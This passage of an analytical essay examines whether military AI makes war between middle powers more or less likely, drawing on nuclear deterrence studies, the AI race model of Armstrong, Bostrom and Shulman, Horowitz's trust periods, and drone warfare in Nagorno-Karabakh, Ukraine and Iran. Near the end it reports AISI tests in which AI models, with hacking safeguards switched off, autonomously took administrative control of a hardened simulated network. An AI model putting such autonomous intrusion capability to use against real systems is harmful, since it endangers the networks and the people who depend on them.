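Scott Sagan objected to Waltz's argument on the grounds that military organisations, rather than states, run nuclear weapons, and that these organisations have their own routines, biases and interests. For nuclear weapons to keep the peace, a state must not attack a rival that is still building its first bomb, both must build forces that can survive an attack, and both must prevent accidental or unauthorised detonations. Waltz thought self-interest would lead states to meet these conditions. Sagan thought military organisations could fail to meet any of them unless civilians kept those organisations under firm control.

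Sagan argued that officers tend to regard war as likely in the long run, so they are more inclined than civilians to fight early, while they have the advantage. Some senior American officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, but civilian leaders rejected the idea. Military services may also prefer buying more weapons to protecting the ones they have. And they follow routines even when circumstances make those routines dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile as scheduled from a Californian base where it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Soviet observers could have taken the launch for an attack.

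Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse than existing ones. The military governed some of the likely candidates or had great influence over their governments. Secret weapons programmes would keep out critics who might notice safety problems, and poorer states might not be able to afford elaborate safeguards.

The argument is stronger for military AI in one respect, because heads of government usually keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves but leave drones and targeting software to much more junior people. A technician who loosens the rule for what counts as a hostile aircraft could change a country's policy on starting a war without any minister knowing.

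The comparison with nuclear proliferation is weaker in other respects. Australia, Japan and Germany have firm civilian control of their armed forces. A faulty drone also does far less damage than a nuclear weapon, and armies lose drones often enough to learn from their mistakes, which is not possible with nuclear war. Accident records are needed to establish whether newer operators have more accidents.

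### Racing and skimping on safety

Competition could weaken safety even in a well-run organisation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically for a race between teams to develop the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

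The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in *n* if there are *n* teams. Gain and cost balance when

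*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, adding teams makes each team less careful, because a team that was unlikely to win anyway has less to lose by taking risks.

With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
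| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

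An army buying weapons differs from these teams. Its competition has no end point, and the second-best air defences in a region are still worth having. A disaster in the model ruins everyone equally, but a faulty drone is most dangerous to the people near it. They may include the army's own soldiers, which gives it a reason for caution that is missing from the model. The army also doesn't design the weapons, though it decides how long to test them and what to let them do.

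The number of teams in the model also does not correspond closely to the number of armed states. If 20 more countries buy autonomous drones, Greece does not acquire 20 more rivals. Most middle powers compete with one or two neighbours, so the model gives little reason to think that the worldwide total matters in itself. But a state, like a team in the model, is still tempted to put a system into service early when a hated rival is close behind.

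### Strength that nobody can count

Ignorance makes the teams in this model safer, but it can make disputes between governments more dangerous. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should usually leave both sides better off. Part of his answer was that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them.

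Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute territory worth 100 and that a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both think their chances of winning are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split to war. But if each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 60, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI makes this sort of mutual overconfidence more likely. Planes and missiles can be counted, but AI "escapes easy counting", and even experts often misjudge what it can do. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its systems.

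Inspectors cannot easily verify limits on military AI. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable physical signature. The difference between a remotely piloted weapon and an autonomous one may be a single checkbox on a screen, according to Altmann and Sauer, and a state could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left.

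Rendall and colleagues write about the United States and China, but their argument applies to any two rivals, so it should cover middle powers as well. It is harder to say how much AI adds to the danger. Armies have always had strengths that outsiders can't measure, such as training and morale, and overconfident governments started wars long before AI. Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that governments that regard automation as unpredictable may be less willing to push a crisis to the brink of war. The bargaining argument holds only if both sides interpret the uncertainty in their own favour, and hidden software alone does not guarantee that they will.

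### Would armies use weapons they can't control?

The main objection to the pessimists is that they assume armies will behave foolishly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that militaries want their systems to work, and that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. Modern armed forces test their equipment rigorously, and the difficulty of testing AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates.

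In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said that around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. No known war has begun by accident in that time. But many of the older systems are poor guides to the new ones, because they sit on ships or at fixed sites and shoot down incoming missiles and shells within limits their operators set in advance. A drone that hunts for vehicles across a border can go wrong in many more ways.

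Pessimists can also doubt that armies will insist on reliable weapons during a war, even if they want them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Israel's use of AI in Gaza as part of a trend of deploying undertested systems despite evidence that they were inaccurate. If so, one of the most technically capable middle powers accepted known errors when it was in a hurry. Testing before delivery may not be enough either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that modern systems are hard to interpret, behave differently on new inputs, and can drift after they enter service. A buyer would have to keep testing for years, perhaps without access to the code.

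The reply is most convincing for nuclear warning and launch systems, where one mistake could be fatal and armies have strong reasons to wait, but Horowitz accepts that a state which fears losing its leadership in a first strike would be more tempted to automate. The reply is weaker for cheap weapons in a war that a state thinks it is losing, because a drone that fails one time in ten may still look better than no drone. Gaza is evidence that an army will tolerate errors in a war already under way, but not that the same army would let software open fire on a neighbour in peacetime, as the swarm scenario requires.

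## The case that the effect depends on who adopts and how

Optimists expect governments to use military AI with some care, and pessimists expect many of them not to. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that both may be right at different times. Trust in a new technology rises and falls out of step with how well it works, and much of the danger comes from this mismatch. The size of the mismatch and the risks a government takes while it lasts depend on the adopter.

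Horowitz developed this framework for nuclear forces. Extending it to a middle power's drones or targeting software is reasonable, because people probably trust machines too much for similar reasons in a missile-warning centre and in an air-defence battery.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz divides the life of a military technology into three periods. In the first, the automation bias period, which he considers the most dangerous, users think a system is better than it is and stop looking for its errors. In the second, the trust gap period, disappointments and accidents have lowered expectations while engineers have kept improving the system, so users trust it less than its performance warrants. In the third, the calibrated period, users have gained enough knowledge and experience that their trust matches the system's performance.

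The Union army probably fought worse in the American Civil War because of a trust gap. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature technology, but leading Union generals preferred the familiar muzzle-loaders.

The order of the periods is not fixed. Some technologies improve so steadily that expectations keep pace. An early accident can make an army distrust a system for years, and good training can let users skip the first period. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found in an experiment that people with little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much.

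Years of experience with a system do not guarantee that operators' trust in it is well calibrated, either. The US Army had used Patriot air-defence missiles since the 1980s when its crews shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War of 2003. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz and colleagues recount that people made the final decision to fire each time, but that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot crews now train on such cases. How a state trains its operators is therefore probably a better guide to its stage than when it bought the system.

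The danger of too little trust is less obvious than the danger of too much. Take again the state that is better off striking once it puts the chance of being attacked above 40 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its warning software detects 90 per cent of real preparations for an attack. When no attack is coming, an early version raises an alarm 20 per cent of the time, and a later version only 2 per cent.

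| What happens | Estimated chance of attack if trust matches performance | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The government starts at 10%, and the early version raises an alarm | 33% | 83%, if the government thinks false alarms are as rare as 2% |
| The government starts at 50%, and the later version reports nothing | 9% | 50%, if the government ignores the software |

Both mistaken governments end up above 40 per cent and strike, although they would have waited if they had known how good their software was. The harm comes from trusting an alarm too much or a reassuring result too little. Distrust also makes a government safer from false alarms, which is why Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be a useful hedge in nuclear warning.

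### Rivals at different stages

States adopt technology at different times, so rivals can be at different stages of adoption when a crisis begins. Horowitz does not pursue this point, but it matters for middle powers because they range from Israel to states that bought their first armed drones last year.

Suppose one state has just bought intelligence software and believes whatever it reports. Its neighbour has better software but stopped trusting it after an embarrassing accident. The first state's software misclassifies an exercise as preparation for an attack, and that state puts its army on alert. The neighbour's software correctly classifies the alert as defensive, but the neighbour's officers ignore the assessment and put their own forces on alert. The first state's software then detects real troop movements, which seem to confirm the false alarm.

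A state that trusts its AI systems to the right degree may read a situation correctly and still be in danger because a neighbour has misread it. The danger in a rivalry therefore depends heavily on the side whose trust is less well calibrated, and neither government can easily tell how much the other trusts its systems.

### Which states are tempted to automate

Horowitz expects the most dangerous uses of AI from nuclear states that doubt their second-strike capability. Automation adds speed and endurance but makes systems somewhat less reliable. The extra speed is of little use to a state whose missiles would survive an attack, but a state that fears losing its leaders and launchers within minutes may accept the risk of error to have software that detects an attack sooner or helps to retaliate when nobody is left to give the order.

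The main historical support for this case is a Soviet system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would have switched it on in a crisis, and a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would have monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one, it would have checked for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would have passed on the authority to launch. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

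Horowitz also contrasts Russia and the United States today. Russia's president has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for such ideas, and in 2016 the general in charge of the country's nuclear bombers said the Air Force planned to put a crew in the new B-21. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be more tempted by automation, but this is only a prediction.

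Russia is an awkward example because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and should be among the states most confident that they could retaliate. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to weak conventional forces, which is different from doubting its ability to retaliate. Weakness can also make governments careful. Sanaei (2021), using data on military disputes, argues that states with poorer control over their nuclear arsenals become more cautious if deterrence fails.

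A secure second-strike capability may also make conventional conflict more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models how each side's temptation to strike first depends on the other's ability to retaliate, and concludes that this temptation makes conventional war much less likely. In Trager's data on nuclear-armed states, moving from an unstable nuclear relationship to a stable one is associated with a 950 per cent rise in the probability of a militarised dispute. If that is right, states with secure arsenals might keep AI out of their launch systems but have more border clashes in which armies use ordinary drones and targeting software.

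Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, so their closest equivalent to second-strike confidence is confidence that their forces could survive a first strike. A state with all its fighters on two airfields has more reason to let software fire its air defences than one with dozens of airfields.

Autocrats may want automation for a different reason, which is to rely on fewer people who could turn against them. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could attack the ruler with their aircraft, whereas a few loyalists in a command post could control many drones. Horowitz suspects that autocrats with nuclear weapons might accept dangerous automation because it reduces the number of officers who could refuse an order. But autocrats like to control force themselves, which makes them wary of delegating it to machines. Many protect themselves from coups by dividing their forces among rival organisations,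 and a single command post would undo that. Israel's use of error-prone targeting software in Gaza suggests that democracies are not reliably careful either.

The pace of technical progress also matters. According to Horowitz, accidents are less likely if progress is very fast, because systems become reliable sooner, or very slow, because armies don't think the systems are ready. The risk is greatest in between, when a system is good enough to impress buyers but still has serious faults. But fast progress brings a different danger, because better tracking would make it easier to find a rival's missile launchers.

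Fast progress could also keep armies from ever reaching the period when crews know how far to trust their systems. Unlike a rifle, which stays the same for years, a drone can have its software replaced by the supplier overnight, and crews who had learned the old version's faults then have to learn the new one's.

Horowitz adds that the answer depends partly on how one interprets the Cold War. If luck prevented an accidental nuclear war, making nuclear systems more complex is inherently dangerous. If planning and training prevented it, militaries may be able to manage the risks of AI in the same way.

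### How new nuclear powers behaved

Military AI is too new for anyone to compare beginners with states that have decades of experience, but nuclear weapons are old enough for that comparison. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) used several statistical models to test whether the length of time a state had owned nuclear weapons affected its military disputes. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with military action, and their opponents were more likely to respond militarily to challenges from them, but both effects reversed over time.

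Learning would explain this pattern, but so would other things. A state that has had nuclear weapons for 20 years usually has more of them and hides them better, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Some of the early danger may also come from alarmed neighbours rather than from the new owner's inexperience. Sung Chul Jung, in a statistical analysis of the years 1950 to 2000, finds that states still developing nuclear weapons become likely targets of preventive attack because other states are unsure what they can do or what they want.

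*Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) builds on Horowitz's result and argues that leaders learn caution by being frightened. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could reliably threaten the United States with missiles from 1959, but made far fewer challenges after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. China became more careful after a war scare with the Soviet Union in 1969, five years after its first nuclear test. Pakistan did so after a crisis with India in 2002, about 12 years after it acquired the bomb. Cohen has only three main cases, and concedes that simultaneous American pressure on Pakistan makes the effect of fear hard to isolate.

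This kind of learning may not carry over to AI. Cohen draws on psychological research that found fear reduces risk-taking only when people believe they have some control over its source. A leader who thinks that machines started a clash and that nobody could have stopped them might not become more cautious. Most failures of a drone or a targeting program also do not frighten heads of government.

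Later studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons change behaviour. An earlier estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states are 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant difference in wars or smaller clashes. They found more low-level conflict, but not more war, in pairs where only one state had nuclear weapons.

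The political science site Good Authority made a simpler comparison, using data up to 2001. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain all averaged fewer disputes after acquiring nuclear weapons than before. The Soviet Union and South Africa averaged more, although the data cover only four years before the Soviet Union acquired them. These averages don't contradict Horowitz's result, because a country's average over several decades can be low even if its first few years with nuclear weapons were dangerous.

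Researchers disagree partly because there are so few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, count 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, 25 of which had no military conflict at all. On their conflict scale from 0 to 6, the average nuclear pair scores 0.25 a year, while India and Pakistan score 3.54. That pair accounts for about a quarter of all the conflict recorded between nuclear-armed states, so statistical results can depend heavily on how researchers treat it.

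Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries separately. They compared each with a weighted average of other pairs of states, with weights chosen to closely match the rivals' record before both had nuclear weapons. They used the average's later record to estimate what would have happened if the rivals had not both become nuclear powers. They also adapted a theory by the political scientist Robert Powell, which implies that nuclear weapons should increase conventional conflict when the weaker side cares more about the dispute.

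| Pair | Both nuclear from | Weaker side's strength relative to the stronger | Who cares more | Predicted conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Under 20% | Pakistan | More | More |
| China and India | 1988 | 47% | Neither cares much | Less | Less |
| United States and North Korea | 2006 | Under 5% | North Korea | More | No clear increase |

Two correct predictions out of three is weak evidence, and the data on North Korea cover only a few years. Still, the results suggest that the same weapon can have different effects in different rivalries.

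All of these studies could also be missing indirect fighting. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. A government that has learned to avoid direct clashes may therefore have shifted to indirect conflict, and drones are easier to hand to an ally or an armed group than most weapons.

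The nuclear record makes it plausible that new owners of a powerful weapon behave differently from established owners. But it is weak evidence of how large or lasting the difference would be for AI, because nuclear weapons change what a state can threaten, while most military AI changes how well it fights and how quickly it decides.

### A secure ally and an isolated state

Australia is close to the safest kind of adopter in this framework. It has no land border, has a powerful ally and keeps its armed forces under civilian control. It also develops and tests uncrewed aircraft with the US Air Force, so it can learn from American mistakes. It has little reason to let software open fire without a person's approval, and is more likely to err by adopting useful systems too slowly. Its main risk of overconfidence is accepting an American system as safe because the Americans do.

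A state might have no allies, a ruler who fears a coup, and few airfields, all minutes from a hostile neighbour. It might also buy finished systems and have few engineers able to test them. The framework predicts that such a state will put AI into service early, trust the seller's promises too much, and give software more authority to fire. The danger should be greatest in the first few years.

The isolated state may not stay riskier than Australia. An army on an active border finds out quickly when its software is wrong, while Australia's systems may go for years without being used against a real enemy. If the isolated state gets through its first few years without a disaster, its crews could become better than Australia's at judging when to trust the software.

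South Korea is harder to classify. Its strong ally and many engineers should make it careful, but North Korean missiles can reach its capital within minutes, which should tempt it to automate. Horowitz does not say how much weight each condition should carry, so the framework gives no clear prediction for such states.

### What would count against this view

A theory under which AI can make war either more or less likely predicts nothing if people apply it only after the event. They can then attribute any accident to overconfidence and any quiet decade to good calibration, and no outcome could prove them wrong.

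Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring trust before any accident happens. An army could ask its crews how often they expect a system to fail and compare their answers with the failure rate in trials. Crews who expect one failure in a hundred when trials show ten are overconfident, whether or not an accident follows. The theory predicts that they will fire on more wrong targets than crews who know the true rate and use the same system on similar missions. If they don't, the theory's central claim is wrong.

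Two other findings would count against the view that the effect depends on who adopts military AI and how. If nuclear states with secure arsenals automated their warning and launch systems sooner than states with vulnerable arsenals, Horowitz would be wrong about which states are more tempted to automate. And if a drone sold to ten countries had the same accident rate in all of them under similar conditions, accidents would depend much more on the drone than on the country using it.

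At least 60 per cent of the states using drones in 2023 were not using them five years earlier. If military AI spreads as quickly, most of its users will be beginners for some time, and by Horowitz's reasoning those should be the most dangerous years.

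## Does military AI help the defender or the attacker?

Deterrence by denial works only if military AI makes attacks more likely to fail, and the evidence from two recent wars seems to conflict. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to break through Armenian defences and won in 44 days. In Ukraine, drones have made open ground so dangerous that both armies advance slowly and with heavy losses. People piloted most of the drones in both wars, so neither is a direct test of AI.

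### How Azerbaijan broke through

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs how Azerbaijan got past the air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian forces had controlled the region, which lies inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, since the 1990s.

Azerbaijan used old crop dusters as bait. By August 2020 it had converted about 60 of these Soviet-built Antonov An-2s to fly by remote control. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, the signals gave away the radars' positions. Azerbaijan then struck the radars with missiles that home in on such signals and with Israeli loitering munitions, of which it had more than 200. Turkish equipment jammed the radars that still worked. Turkish TB2 drones could then hunt for tanks and guns with little risk of being shot down. In the first phase of the war, drones and loitering munitions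 destroyed around 60 air-defence systems.

Armenia's weaknesses made this much easier. Most of its missile batteries were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not detect small, slow aircraft. Others detected the TB2s but could not reach them, and the batteries shared too little data to pass a target to one that might have reached it. Armenia also lacked the equipment to jam the drones' radio links. According to a count of documented losses, it shot down 26 drones and loitering munitions, only two of them TB2s. Later in the war, newer Russian jammers and missiles took away much of the drones' advantage, but they were too few and came too late.

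The most autonomous weapon involved was probably the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals without an operator and dates from the last century.

### Were the drones decisive?

Many observers thought so. Calcara and colleagues quote Agnes Callamard and James Rogers, who expected that better drones would soon "help decide the fate of nations". They also quote a German military institute that thought Germany's army would have had little chance against Azerbaijan's.

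Calcara and colleagues disagree. They see air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft survives by avoiding detection, and a defender by concealing its radars. Success depends on crews skilled at hiding and finding, and on jammers, missiles and artillery that work together. Some of the same drones that succeeded in Nagorno-Karabakh had failed against better defences in Libya and Syria. In Idlib, Syria, in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian radars and then attacked with drones. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians switched from mobile phones to paper.

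Drones did not help the weaker side in Nagorno-Karabakh either. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, more than three times as much as Armenia, and Turkey supplied equipment, trained operators and, by some accounts, commanders for the drone campaign. In the most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to the city of Shusha. They fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range, in fog that kept the drones out.

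This is convincing evidence that drones were not enough, but it does not show that Azerbaijan could have won without them. In April 2016 Azerbaijan had attacked with a similar advantage in money and some of the same Israeli munitions, and gained only small strips of land, although a ceasefire ended the fighting after four days. By 2020 it had added the TB2s and much more Turkish help, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. *The drone revolution?* follows Calcara and colleagues in dividing analysts into believers and sceptics, and notes that this leaves little room for combining the two views. Nagorno-Karabakh is a good reason to combine them, since a weapon that is decisive against one opponent can be useless against another. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely win wars between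 states because air defences can stop them, and Azerbaijan won after removing Armenia's air defences.

### Why the front in Ukraine barely moves

A unit that tries to advance in Ukraine has to cross roughly 10 to 20 kilometres of ground that surveillance drones watch day and night. Once they spot it, artillery and small attack drones can reach it within minutes. Most of the attack drones cost a few hundred dollars, and a pilot wearing video goggles steers each one into its target. Both armies now seldom mass vehicles and instead send soldiers forward in twos and threes, which makes it hard to exploit any gap they find.

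Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. Drones can do this much damage despite their failure rate because they are cheap. If each costs $500 and 70 per cent fail, each one that reaches its target costs about $1,700, far less than an armoured vehicle.

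Russia was on the offensive for most of 2025 but took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory. By British and Ukrainian estimates, around 400,000 of its soldiers were killed or wounded in the process. In January 2026, Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that Russia's main offensives since 2024 had advanced 15 to 70 metres a day.

Drones are only one reason defenders have had the advantage in Ukraine. Minefields, trenches and artillery stopped Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, when attack drones were scarcer, and neither side's crewed aircraft can safely fly over the other's lines. But drones cause most of the losses, so they probably matter a good deal.

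The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox's argument that drones in Ukraine and Gaza have been strategically irrelevant because they cannot take territory, hold it or seal a border. That is a fair objection to relying on drones for conquest, but denial requires less of them, since a defender only has to stop the other side from taking ground.

Calcara and colleagues' argument holds up better, at least for the aircraft they studied, which weigh more than 600 kilograms. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. The argument fits small drones less well because they fly low, there are thousands of them, and most air-defence missiles are far too expensive to fire at them. Even so, jamming stops many of these drones, and their success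 rate depends heavily on pilot skill, as the theory would predict.

### What onboard AI adds

A drone pilot often loses the video link in the last few hundred metres before the target, where jamming is strong and hills or buildings block the signal. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot chooses a target and marks it on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it in the image and steers towards it.

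Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The same improvement is possible without AI. By 2025 both armies were also flying drones that trail a thin optical cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands so that jammers cannot block them. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag.

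Better drone guidance helps whichever side can see its target. In Ukraine that is usually the side that stays still, because soldiers in a covered trench are harder to spot than soldiers crossing a field. Software that recognises camouflaged positions could reduce this advantage by letting an attacker find and destroy the defender's drone crews before moving. AI that steers drones therefore probably strengthens defence for now, but AI that searches images could weaken it. The effect depends on how much harder it remains to find a hidden crew than a moving vehicle.

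### One-sided and shared access

Who had the weapons explains much of the contrast between the two wars. Armenia had only a few small reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions of its own, whereas Russia and Ukraine both have enormous numbers of drones. The invented example of a government that values a piece of territory at 100 shows why this difference matters.

| Who has effective drones and targeting software | Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's expected loss | Attack is worth |
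|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% | 30 | +30 |
| Attacker only | 80% | 20 | +60 |
| Defender only | 40% | 50 | −10 |
| Both sides | 50% | 60 | −10 |

When only the attacker has the weapons, it can expect fewer losses and a better chance of winning. When both sides have them, the attacker still has an even chance of winning, but its losses would be too high to make war worthwhile. This result assumes that the weapons increase losses more than they help the attacker break through, which fits Ukraine so far but may not fit every war. Wider access can also raise the danger before lowering it. If neither of two rivals has drones and one buys them first, that country has the attacker's advantage shown in the second row of the table until its rival buys them too, which moves the pair to the last row.

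A government that foresees a stalemate has good reason not to attack, but a stalemate also makes a war hard to end once it has begun. Many wars end because one side is clearly losing. When the front moves only a few dozen metres a day, it isn't clear which side is losing, and each government can keep hoping that the other will run out of soldiers, money or allies.

Drones also protect whoever holds the ground, including an invader. Russia occupies about a fifth of Ukraine, and Ukrainian counter-attacks have to cross the same kind of open fields as Russian attacks. This gives the next aggressor a reason to seize land quickly, before the defender's drones are in place, and then hold it with its own. Ukraine's raid into Russia in August 2024 followed part of that pattern. Ukrainian troops crossed a thinly guarded stretch of the border and took around 1,000 square kilometres of the Kursk region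 within weeks. Russia took until the following spring to recover nearly all of it.

Ukraine's experience may still deter governments elsewhere from attacking, but only those that expect their own war to go the same way. Governments can misjudge how a war will go, as Russia's leaders did in 2022 when they expected a quick victory.

### Surprise and distance in the Middle East

Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 was another case of unequal strength. Israeli agents had smuggled drones past Iran's border defences, and on the first night they used them against air defences and missile launchers while crewed jets attacked. Israel could soon fly over much of western Iran. Ukraine had bypassed Russia's border defences in the same way less than two weeks earlier, when it launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian bomber bases. Ukraine's security service said that software could finish a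 drone's flight if the pilot lost contact.

Iran sent about 1,000 drones towards Israel in 12 days. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them, since slow aircraft that fly for hours give a defender plenty of time. Iran's ballistic missiles, which arrive in minutes, did much more damage. Most of the drones flew to fixed coordinates, so this is weak evidence of how drones that choose their own targets would have fared.

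The American and Israeli campaign of 2026 offers more direct evidence about AI, because machine vision helped the attackers find Iranian missile launchers. A mobile launcher survives mainly by hiding, and software that quickly searches images reduces the time it can safely spend in the open. But the attackers also had stealthy aircraft, satellites and excellent intelligence, so AI may have sped up a campaign that would have succeeded anyway. A middle power without control of the air would still need a way to strike the launchers it found.

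### Breaking into computer networks

Military forces depend on computer networks, so a state that hacked its neighbour's air-defence system might be able to blind it without launching decoys. The phone hacking in Idlib was a smaller attack of the same kind.

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that make the possibility more serious. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI gave the models the goal and no further help.

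| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's weaknesses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

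The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security staff were watching for intruders. An important Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services directly, so they began almost as if they had already broken in. On the other hand, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because more money, better tools or a human guide might have improved them. In a separate evaluation on real systems, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

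For a middle power, the test is therefore better evidence of what an intruder could do inside a network than of how it would get in. That is still worrying, because a spy or a careless contractor can provide access, and a state with few security staff may notice nothing for 15 hours. The test did not cover whether a model could stay hidden from a team looking for it or disable a working air-defence system.

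### Finding flaws in order to repair them

A state could run the same model against its own networks and repair the flaws it finds. Unlike an attacker, it would have the designs, permission to experiment and no need to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 20 flaws and its owner repairs 18. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other two, it has a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if both sides use similar models, the flaws that the owner missed are probably hard for the attacker to find too. If the chance of finding each is 10 per cent, the chance of finding at least one falls to 19 per cent.

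This assumes that the owner repairs flaws before anyone attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. An attacker's software can tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or doesn't. A defender's software has no clear signal of success, and it acts on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. So a person has to weigh each change. This probably limits armed forces more than most organisations, since few commanders would let software alter an air-defence network during a crisis.

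The evidence so far is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month in autumn 2026. Officials had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, often using cheap models that anyone can download. Organisations that had neglected basic precautions were the most exposed. Most of these attacks were not between militaries, but a military network without those precautions would be vulnerable too.

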